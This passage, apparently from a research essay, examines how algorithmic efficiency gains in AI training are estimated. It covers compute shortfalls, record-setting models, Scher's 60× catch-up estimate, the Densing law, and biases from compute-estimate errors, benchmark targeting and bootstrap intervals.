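| 10× | 1.6× | 40% |
| 50× | 3.7× | 27% |
| 100× | 5.8× | 24% |
| 1,000× | 35× | 19% |

A small error in the ratio of training tokens to parameters wastes little compute, but an error of a factor of a thousand wastes nearly all of it. GPT-3's ratio was about 12 times too low, so by this formula it needed 1.7 times as much compute as it would have with the best ratio. That is at the bottom of the range that Ho and colleagues found, so the formula may understate the waste for large models.

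The last column shows why a developer might deliberately choose a high ratio. Wen and colleagues note that some models are trained on more than 50 times the Chinchilla amount of data. At 50 times, the model needs 3.7 times as much training compute as one trained at the Chinchilla ratio, but is only about a quarter of the size. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, so the smaller model takes less compute to run. These savings offset the extra training compute once the model has processed about eleven times as many tokens as the larger model would have been trained on, which makes the choice sensible for a widely used product.

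Choosing to give a small model a lot of extra training counts as a shortfall of about 0.57 orders of magnitude, because best practice is measured by training compute alone. If more developers make this choice each year, the average model's training efficiency will improve more slowly even though nobody's methods have got worse. The main equation of Ho and colleagues allows for this to some extent, because it treats parameters and data separately. Mertens and colleagues use only total compute, so in their regression a small model with extra training looks like a badly made one.

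### Repeated passes over small datasets

Many early language models trained only on the text supplied with the benchmark, which for Penn Treebank is less than a million words. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) trained a medium-sized LSTM on it for 39 passes. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the benefit of repetition drops significantly after about four passes. If the LSTM learned nothing from the later passes, about 90% of its compute was wasted, a shortfall of one order of magnitude. The actual waste was probably smaller, because the LSTM used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and makes repeated text harder to memorise.

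This shortfall can disappear from the data. Ho and colleagues count each dataset only once in their main analysis, so the LSTM's recorded compute is 39 times too low and the model looks more efficient than it was. If early models repeated their data more than later ones did, counting each dataset once makes progress look too slow.

Counting the passes should then raise the estimated rate, but the refits by Ho and colleagues do not settle whether it does. Even when they gave less weight to later passes, the median halving time was 5.7 months if they excluded models with an unknown number of passes and 9.2 months if they counted those models as single-pass.

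### Small budgets and experimental models

Academics write most research papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from industry. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports that few academics train models from scratch, so their share of trained models is probably smaller than their share of papers.

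A model trained with very little compute may still be at best practice for its modest score. But a laboratory with little compute can do fewer trial runs and gets less practice at training models. *$100K or 100 Days* describes an apparent gap in expertise at larger-scale training and reports that most academic set-ups consist of a single machine. Incentives also matter. In *revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the 2022 image-classifier study, one participant points out that techniques for large models often perform worse than older methods when scaled down, and that researchers have little reason to make algorithms work really well on small budgets.

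Mertens and colleagues came closest to a measurement when they estimated how efficiently each major developer uses compute relative to a group of small developers. The advantage was 2.3× for DeepSeek, about 5× for Meta, 6× for Google and 60× for Microsoft and Nvidia. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. The comparison group is made up of developers whose models use little compute, which is not the same as academia.

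These advantages may come from something other than better tuning. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data (text written by other AI models) can do. Phi's compute total excludes the compute used to produce that text.

Large companies train inefficient models too. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency among models from the ten major developers alone. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. These figures also reflect noise and specialisation, since a model built for code may do badly on a general test even if it was trained well.

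Some researchers publish inefficient models to test an idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained LSTMs long after transformers had replaced them, to compare how the two designs scale. In a dataset organised by publication date, these LSTMs would look like very inefficient recent models, needing up to 29 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss. More often, researchers test one component and leave everything else at standard settings. There seems to be no general estimate of how much this reduces efficiency, although the copied GPT-3 learning rate shows that the reduction can be a factor of two.

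### When weak models bias the trend

If the average shortfall is constant, weak models only add scatter around the trend, and a large sample can average out much of it. If the distribution is bell-shaped, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. With 200 models spread evenly over ten years, all at one performance level, the yearly trend would have a standard error of only about 0.015 orders of magnitude per year. With 20 models over two years, the standard error would be about 0.24, which is larger than many differences researchers want to detect.

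A changing shortfall biases the estimated trend, much more so in short datasets than in long ones. Suppose the typical model was at best practice in 2012 and used ten times too much compute by 2023. The average shortfall would have grown by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, so a whole-sample estimate of 2.6× a year would correspond to a true rate of 3.2×. For the true rate to be 10×, the typical model in 2023 would have had to use over a million times too much compute, which is not believable. Over two years, the same tenfold change in the shortfall would turn a true rate of 8× a year into an estimate of 2.6×.

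Whitfill objects that a constant average shortfall can still cause bias if the shortfall varies with compute. If academic models used 10^20 FLOP, industry models used 10^23, and academic models always had an extra shortfall of 0.5, a regression would overestimate the effect of compute by 17%. If the true gain were 3.2× a year and compute grew fourfold a year, the regression would estimate only 2.2×.

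Discarding the academic models would remove this particular bias, but so would giving each group its own constant, which keeps the data.

### Are academic models falling further behind?

The gap in compute between industry and academia has grown. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) looked at 650 notable models and classed the top quarter by compute as large-scale. Academic laboratories made about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s, while teams entirely from industry made about 81% in 2022. These figures don't measure how efficiently either group used its compute.

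There appear to be no data on how the efficiency gap between academia and industry has changed over time. Mertens and colleagues could not even test whether individual companies' advantages had changed, because they had too few models from each company.

Their regressions allow an indirect check. If smaller developers had fallen further behind, removing them should make progress look faster. In the full sample, the shared efficiency gain between the first and last periods was 7.5×, or about 3.5× a year. With only the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of 2.2×, or about 1.6× a year. Taken at face value, this means that other developers were catching up. The evidence is weak, because the smaller sample's time coefficient is 0.307 with a standard error of 0.230, so the difference could easily be chance. Many models from smaller developers are also adapted from models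 that larger companies released, and inherit their efficiency. But the result doesn't support the idea that weak academic runs made the trend look slower in this period.

Excluding academic models also has drawbacks. Compute rises almost everywhere from year to year, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of better methods. Models with unusually little compute for their date help with this, and many of them come from small laboratories. If excluding them halved the spread in compute at a given date, from 1 order of magnitude to 0.5, factor-of-two errors in the compute figures would reduce the estimated effect of compute by 27% instead of 8%.

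Small developers can also be very efficient. Among the major developers, the minimum compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 over the sample period. Mertens and colleagues report a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers are included. They give no details of the model responsible. A single wrong compute figure, or a model trained specifically for the test, could produce such a result. Still, a rule that excludes small developers because they are inefficient on average could remove the most efficient model in the dataset.

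### Whether catching up is progress

Some of the argument for excluding weak models assumes that only improvements in best practice are real progress. Mertens and colleagues instead define shared progress as the improvement in average efficiency, whether it comes from new methods or from wider use of existing ones. This definition is reasonable because a technique that only one company uses does not reduce the compute other developers need until they adopt it, and the savings from adoption are just as real.

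It is also hard to separate new methods from better use of old ones. Researchers count the Chinchilla correction as progress, although it only changed how developers divide their compute between parameters and data. Improving the learning rate likewise only changes a number. The LSTM was twenty years old when Melis and colleagues showed how well it could perform, and the field seems to have learned something useful from their result.

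Counting everything together is a problem because it combines gains from catching up, which are limited, with gains from new methods, which may not be. If the 7.5× and 2.2× estimates were both exact, about 60% of the shared gain, in orders of magnitude, would have come from smaller developers closing the gap. That part of the trend would end once they had caught up, no matter how quickly the leading companies kept improving.

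## Keeping only the models that set efficiency records

Researchers can exclude weak models without deciding in advance which ones are weak, by choosing a performance level and keeping only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that reached it. For language models, this method's central estimates of efficiency gains range from about 10× to 60× a year, far above the roughly 3× from most whole-sample fits. But most of the lines behind these estimates are fitted to fewer than ten models, and removing one model can change a line's estimated yearly gain a thousandfold.

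### The procedure

1. Choose a performance level and find every model that reaches or exceeds it.
2. Sort those models by release date.
3. Keep the first one, then each later model that used less compute than all the models before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the log compute of the models kept, against date. The yearly fall is the estimate of g for that level.
5. Repeat for other levels and combine the slopes, for example by taking their median.

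Keeping only the record-setting models removes the need to estimate how performance rises with compute, which is the least reliable number in a whole-sample fit. But it discards most of the data, and it can't show that efficiency stood still or got worse, because each record-setting model uses less compute than the one before.

### AlexNet and its successors

Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), made an early record-based estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They chose as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of ImageNet images. They took 16 designs, retrained most of them from open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to first match AlexNet. Their chart shows the six record-holders in blue and the other ten models in grey. The table lists all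 six and three of the others.

| Model | Compute saving over AlexNet | Record? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1× | Yes |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 0.7× | No |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3× | Yes |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 2.2× | No |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11× | Yes |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 21× | Yes |
| MobileNet v2 (2018) | 13× | No |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25× | Yes |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44× | Yes |

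The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Hernandez and Brown report that it halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year.

A good model can miss an efficiency record, as ResNet-50 did. It eventually reached 92.8% accuracy, far above AlexNet, but it was larger than it needed to be to match AlexNet. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it, it became 2.1 times as efficient at AlexNet's level. The procedure therefore discards some good models that their developers built for a harder target.

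Small choices about training also changed the result. Many models first matched AlexNet on the 31st pass through the data, when the training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often made the measured efficiency two to four times as high, with little effect on final accuracy. AlexNet needed all 90 passes to reach its final score, but it was within 0.3 percentage points of that score after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×, and the halving time would have been longer, at about 18 months.

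### How the performance level changes the rate

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of progress would depend on the accuracy level they chose, so they also measured it at the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-50. The halving time at that level was 17 months, close to the first result. They found much faster progress on other tasks, but each of those estimates compared only two models. In machine translation, for example, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months.

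The much larger effect that Erdil and Besiroglu found on ImageNet appears almost entirely at the highest accuracies. Their halving time shortens only from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy on a model's first guess to 5.4 months at 84%, but it falls to 0.7 months at 88%, which would be a gain of more than 200,000× a year. The best models trained without extra data scored only about 87%, so the 0.7-month figure probably reflects very few models.

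Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of nine months for their whole sample, and suggest that Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is longer partly because AlexNet's performance level is low. This is hard to believe, because AlexNet scored about 63% on this measure and Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate at 60% is eight months. A likelier reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained the old models with newer software. They believe their version of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original, which would make later progress look smaller.

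### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The 44× gain leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy and there was no earlier compute figure to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown think this unmeasured progress may be larger than the gain they measured. They guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. A record-based series that starts with AlphaGo would leave out that gain.

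Catch-up progress differs from progress at the capability frontier. Researchers can measure catch-up progress from release dates, scores and compute. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the best available performance, for a given growth in compute. To measure it, researchers would need to know, for example, how much compute the methods of 2012 would need to match a model from 2018. Nobody trains a model that large with the old methods, so researchers usually train several smaller ones and extrapolate.

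Either rate could be faster. Aaron Scher, a researcher on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives two reasons why catch-up may be faster. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of the first model to reach a capability, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try. But if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there could replace an enormous amount of compute.

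### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Scher wrote *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in December 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI, correcting a few that looked wrong, and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. He ran the procedure for index scores from 5 to 65, in steps of 5. His main analysis uses only models whose compute figures Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

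| Level | Models reaching it | Records | Dates of first and last record | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
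| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× | 0 |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | Sep 2025 | – | 0 |

The median of the twelve slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, which means a 16× gain each year and a halving time of 2.9 months. The weighted mean is 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. He chose the weights by judgement, giving less to the lowest levels because high levels matter more to him and many weak models are missing from the data. He gave no weight to levels 50 and above, where the records span less than two months.

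Most of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from level 45. Without that level, the same weights give about 25× a year. This is a good reason to prefer the median, as Epoch AI does. However, Epoch AI adds that results like 30,000× somewhat undermine trust in the whole approach.

The twelve slopes are also not independent, because a model that scores 50 counts at every lower level too. GPT-4 is the first model at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. The last records at levels 30 to 50 all fall on 10 September 2025, so the same model is probably the last point on all five lines. If Epoch AI's compute figure for that model were too low, all five lines would be too steep.

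Scher repeated the analysis with stricter and looser standards for the compute figures. The last column of this table leaves out the short series at level 50 and above, which he gave no weight.

| Models included | Weighted mean | Median, all levels | Median, levels 5 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a compute estimate | 55× | 70× | 17× |
| Confident or likely | 57× | 16× | 17× |
| Confident only | 47× | 13× | 19× |

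The median over all levels ranges from 13× to 70× a year, mostly because the highest levels give implausible slopes when the uncertain figures are included, one of them more than 10^16× a year. The median over the nine lower levels barely changes. The estimate for this index and period is therefore fairly steady at about 17× a year, even though the estimates for most individual levels are too noisy to trust.

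Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their 2025 benchmark paper. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they considered the method less reliable than their main one because it had so little data. Scher replies that their main method has the same weakness, since it estimates the effect of compute from just 12 Llama models.

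### Removing one model at a time

To see how much individual models affected the trend, Scher removed each record-holder in turn, recalculated the records and refitted the line. The records had to be recalculated because removing one model can make others record-holders.

At eight of the nine levels from 5 to 45, removing any single model left the rate at about 8× a year or higher. The exception was level 10, which has only three records, and where removing one model could lower the rate to 1.2×. Removing a model could raise the rate by much more, and at level 40 it raised the rate from 17× to about 17,000×.

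Scher concludes that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. The test supports this for single models and suggests that a rate of 3× is too low for this dataset. But he refitted each level separately, so the test does not show how the combined rate changes when a model that affects several lines is removed from all of them.

In a comment, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 inefficient. He objected that they drove the result, since both were first to reach a level and later models could beat them easily. He proposed reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

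Scher pointed out that the rates at levels 30, 35 and 40 were 17× to 26× without either model. When he reran everything without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong, but noted that the mean had still moved a lot and suspected that Grok 3 alone was responsible. Scher reports that removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at level 45 from 4.48 to 3.52, and that change alone is enough to bring the weighted mean down to 44×.

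Shah also objected to how widely the results varied. With only confident compute figures, the rates run from 1.2× to 19,000×, and he argued that a method this sensitive to choices that should not matter is unreliable. Scher accepted that no particular number deserved much confidence. He took other evidence into account and estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. That evidence included a study of the price of running models, which attributed a gain of only about 3× a year to better algorithms.

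By the end they disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah thought 16× to 26× was a reasonable estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls, though perhaps slightly high, and he agreed that 3× was too low. But he thought the higher range overstated catch-up progress more broadly, because developers increasingly train for benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use.

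### A pair of Qwen models

Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen as a check that doesn't depend on a fitted line. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, scored higher and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. If efficiency improves 57× a year, an elevenfold reduction in compute should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the fast estimate.

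The comparison has the advantage that Qwen published enough detail to calculate compute fairly accurately, and the older model was not wasteful for its time. But Scher chose the newer model partly because he expected it to be especially efficient. Qwen3-8B, which came closest to the older model's score, used more compute.

The newer model also needed more computation to answer questions. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that this cost $38 instead of $3.40. Reasoning does not seem to explain the whole saving, though, because the two models had very similar scores on a different set of tests before the newer one was trained to reason.

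### Two forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and Shah each forecast the least compute that any model would have used to reach 65 by a year later.

Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold saving, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's was 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold saving, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Even the upper end of Shah's interval is a saving of almost 4-fold.

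The published scores can't be used to check the forecasts because the index changed. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis removed three benchmarks in January 2026, within weeks of the forecasts. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps. On the version released in August, the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had passed 65 on the old version almost a year earlier. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. Judging the forecasts properly would require running the 2025 tests on the efficient models of 2026 and estimating their training compute.

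There are indirect signs that small models kept catching up. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. But a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute, because a developer can train a small model on a lot of data.

### The Densing law

The same problem affects a well-known record-based trend in model size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

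density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

To find the numerator, they trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law for their loss on the answers to test questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to test score, using larger models as well. By working backwards through the two curves, they could convert any model's score into the size of the reference model that would match it, assuming the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens. A density of 3 means the model performs like a reference model three times its size.

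The sample was 29 open models released since February 2023, tested on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The researchers fitted a line to the upper envelope of the data, meaning the highest density that any model had reached by each date:

ln(highest density) = A·t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.007, which means the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, or grew about 12× a year. A later version covers 51 models up to April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development* gives that version's doubling time as 3.5 months, or about 11× a year.

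Because density puts all models on one scale, the researchers could fit a single line through the records instead of a separate one for each level. A large model also cannot set a record through size alone. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was among the best open models at the time, but not the densest. However, the method depends on the reference curve, which the researchers extrapolated from small models to much larger ones.

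The rate measures the fall in parameters, not in training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If next year's model matches this year's with one-twelfth as many parameters but five times as many tokens, training compute falls by a factor of only 2.4. Since the reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion looks denser even if its methods are no better.

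The growth also depends on what the tests measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open models recalled facts and regressed accuracy on model size and release date. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, indistinguishable from zero, while the Densing law would imply about 1.3. The two are not strictly comparable, because the regression follows the average model and the Densing law follows only the densest. But the densest models would have had to improve far faster than the rest to explain a gap that large, and a limit on how many facts a parameter can store is a simpler explanation.

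## How records can misstate progress

The lowest recorded compute for a given score can fall even if nobody has found a better method. Developers may have released more models, or someone may have entered a wrong figure in a database. Most such distortions make progress look too fast, but some make it look too slow.

### More models bring better records

Suppose the compute used by models at one performance level varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The model that uses the least compute tends to be further below the average in a larger group.

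| Number of models | Expected best, in standard deviations below the mean | In orders of magnitude | Compute relative to the average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 11% |

If the number of models rises from 10 to 100, the record falls by 0.29 orders of magnitude. That looks like a twofold gain in efficiency, even though methods haven't changed. If the rise took three years, it would make a true gain of 3.2× a year look like 4×.

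A record series also gains models by chance, even if developers release the same number every year and make no progress. Without progress, the tenth model has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has one in a hundred. Adding up these chances for the first 80 models gives about five expected records. In Scher's data, 80 models reached an index score of 5 and seven of them set records, so the number of records is little evidence of progress.

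The size of the fall is better evidence. By chance alone, the best of 80 models should be about 2.4 standard deviations better than the first. Over the 2.4 years of Scher's series, that would produce a fall of 2× a year if the standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 4× a year if it is 0.6. The 41-fold gap found by Mertens and colleagues implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. Scher's line for this level falls by 16× a year, so luck could plausibly explain up to half of the slope in orders of magnitude.

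This kind of luck matters most at the start of a series. Once methods have improved enough, old models can no longer hold the record, and a new model only has to beat other recent ones. If the number of recent models then stays constant, the record falls at the true rate. But five of the nine series that Scher gave any weight last a year or less, so they may never get past this early stage.

Luck matters much less if models differ only in how far they fall short of best practice, because no model can then use less compute than best practice requires. Suppose shortfalls average 0.3 orders of magnitude and follow an exponential distribution, with many models close to best practice and a few far from it. The best of n models is then 0.3/n orders of magnitude above best practice on average, which is 0.03 for 10 models and 0.003 for 100. Raising the number of models from 10 to 100 lowers the record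 compute by only 6%. The number of models still matters in a small sample, since going from one model to 10 lowers the record by almost half.

If a model's compute is underestimated, the model can appear to use less compute than best practice requires. A larger sample will contain more extreme errors of this kind, so in a very large sample the record may reflect mostly noise. Partial frontiers, a tool from production economics, reduce the effect of sample size by comparing each model with the best of a fixed number of others.

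### Errors in compute estimates

The lowest compute figure sets the record, and it may be the lowest because it is an underestimate. If true compute and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, error accounts for half of a record-holder's apparent advantage on average. The best of ten models then looks 4.5 times as efficient as the average model but is only about twice as efficient. The best of 100 looks almost 12 times as efficient but is only 3.4 times as efficient.

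A single mistake can have a large effect. In the example with nine invented models, the best model in year 2 used 10^23 FLOP. The table shows what happens if someone records its compute as ten times too low or too high.

| Estimate | Correct figure (23.0) | Ten times too low (22.0) | Ten times too high (24.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-based | 3.2× | 10× | 3.2× |
| Mean | 1.8× | 2.7× | 1.3× |
| Median | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× |

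The low figure changes the record-based rate from 3.2× to 10× a year. The mean changes less because the error is averaged over three models, and the median does not change because the wrong figure is still the lowest of the three. The high figure has no effect on the record-based rate because the model no longer beats the record from year 1 and drops out of the series. In a longer series, a figure that is too high would usually have some effect, but one that is too low would still distort the rate more.

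Early versions of Scher's analysis gave much faster rates, such as 200× a year, because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. The models he names include Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. After he checked and corrected the influential entries, the main result was 57× a year.

Checking only the influential models is a sensible use of time, but it mostly catches compute estimates that are too low. A model whose compute is overestimated rarely sets a record, so researchers have little reason to check it. Some efficient models could therefore be missing from the corrected frontier.

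### Anthropic's compute figures

Outsiders sometimes overestimate the compute used to train a whole company's models. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to do this with Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

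According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the statement, the limit includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. So the gap does not come from outsiders counting a stage that Anthropic leaves out. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had published a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, considered what it would imply if they had used a quarter of that. His revised guess has half as much hardware, training in a number format that runs at half the speed. He also pointed out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26.

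If every figure in a series is four times too high, the whole line moves up by 0.6 orders of magnitude and the slope doesn't change. But record series usually mix developers. Suppose a Claude model sets the first record, an open model with published training details sets the last one two years later, and efficiency really improves at 3.2× a year. If the Claude figure is four times too high, the rate appears to be 6.3× a year. If the Claude model comes last instead, the same error makes the rate appear to be only 1.6× a year, and may keep the model from counting as a record at all.

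Errors in compute estimates that grow over time also bias estimates based on the capability frontier. On the index of Ho and colleagues, the best available capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of compute a year by their Llama slopes. If compute at the frontier appears to grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, better methods account for the remaining 0.8, or 6.3× a year. But if the compute estimates were accurate at first and four times too high three years later, compute really grew by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and better methods would account for 1.0, or 10× a year.

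McCandlish's remark is therefore a reason to suspect that some estimates of progress at the capability frontier are too low, but readers can't tell from it how large the correction should be. Nesov's factor of four is one person's guess about one group of models. Researchers also can't simply replace the old figures, because an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP isn't enough to determine how much compute any particular model used.

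### Missing models and first records

The first model in a series counts as a record no matter how much compute it used. GPT-4 starts Scher's four lowest series and scored 21.5 on the index. Scher thinks it was probably the first model to pass 20, and perhaps 10 and 15, but not 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8.3 several months earlier, but there was no estimate of its compute.

The series for a score of 5 therefore starts with the compute used to train GPT-4, which scored 21.5. If a model with a tenth of that compute had reached 5 by the same date, a line from the first record to the last would fall more slowly, by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and the estimate for a score of 5 would be roughly 6× a year instead of 16×.

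Grok 3 is a more extreme case. It was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher says, methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Most of the difference must come from Grok 3's larger shortfall or from an error in one of the compute figures. Even without Grok 3, the rate at this level is far too fast to believe.

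With better data, Grok 3 might not have been a record. OpenAI's o1 reached a similar level earlier and plausibly used less compute, but Scher left it out because he had no good compute estimate for it. Including it would have made the line less steep.

Models missing from the end of a series have the opposite effect and make progress look too slow. If a company trains a very efficient model but doesn't disclose its compute, the record stays too high. For this reason, Shah expects that missing proprietary models usually make estimates of progress too low. It is unclear whether he is right about Scher's dataset, where the clearest gaps are near the start of the series.

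Scher also tried starting in July 2024, which removes GPT-4. The median stayed at about 17× a year and the weighted mean rose to about 71×, so GPT-4 does not seem to explain the fast result. But the later start also creates new first records, some of which may be just as wasteful. Leaving out the first record in every series would be a more direct check, although it would remove a data point from series that have only a few.

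### Training for the test

Developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it equally good at other tasks. Epoch AI warns that its Capabilities Index, the regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' index, overestimates some models for this reason. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively.

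This matters for efficiency records because open models may be overrepresented among the record-holders. Their developers often publish parameter and token counts, so their compute is easier to estimate. If the last model in a one-year series looks 0.1 capability units better than it is, its efficiency looks 1.8 times as high as it is, and a true rate of 3.2× a year looks like 5.7×.

Leaked test questions also tend to favour later models, because the questions have had longer to spread online. Shah thought this was probably a small problem in Scher's analysis.

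Both problems, if they get worse over time, also affect whole-sample estimates. Estimates based on records are more vulnerable because a model with an exaggerated score can qualify for a level that it would not normally reach with its compute. The ten most capable models on Ho and colleagues' index were within only about 0.2 units of each other, which is equivalent to a threefold difference in compute.

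A record on a single benchmark may reflect only specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall capability would predict. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. An index that combines many tests reduces this problem.

Combining tests doesn't remove every bias, though. Developers may report only their most flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests, collects results from independent leaderboards and requires at least four benchmarks per model. Test settings can also differ. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic's comparison of Claude and OpenAI models used different settings for the two companies.

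The choice of tasks can also favour newer models. Scher's index included tasks in which a model uses software tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. Older models therefore score worse than they would on the tasks of their time, and appear to have needed more compute for a given score. Scher accepts this, but argues that current tasks are the ones people care about. Using current tasks is reasonable for finding out how little compute developers need to reach today's useful abilities, but less suitable for measuring how much methods have improved in general.

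### Uncertainty intervals for records

The bootstrap produced the intervals for the whole-sample estimates. It works for averages, which each model affects only slightly, but it fails for records because a record depends on one model.

*CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof that the bootstrap fails for a sample's highest value, and the same reasoning applies to the lowest. Each draw misses the record-holder with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. For large n, this is approximately 1/e, or 37%. About 63% of the redrawn datasets therefore contain the record-holder and give the same record as the original data.

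By the same calculation, one of the three best models holds the record in 95% of the redrawn datasets. The resulting interval runs from the observed record up to about the third-best model, so it never includes values below the record, where best practice must lie if the figures contain no noise. More data does not help, because the percentages stay the same. If the record is a mistake in the database, that mistake sets the record in 63% of the redrawn datasets.

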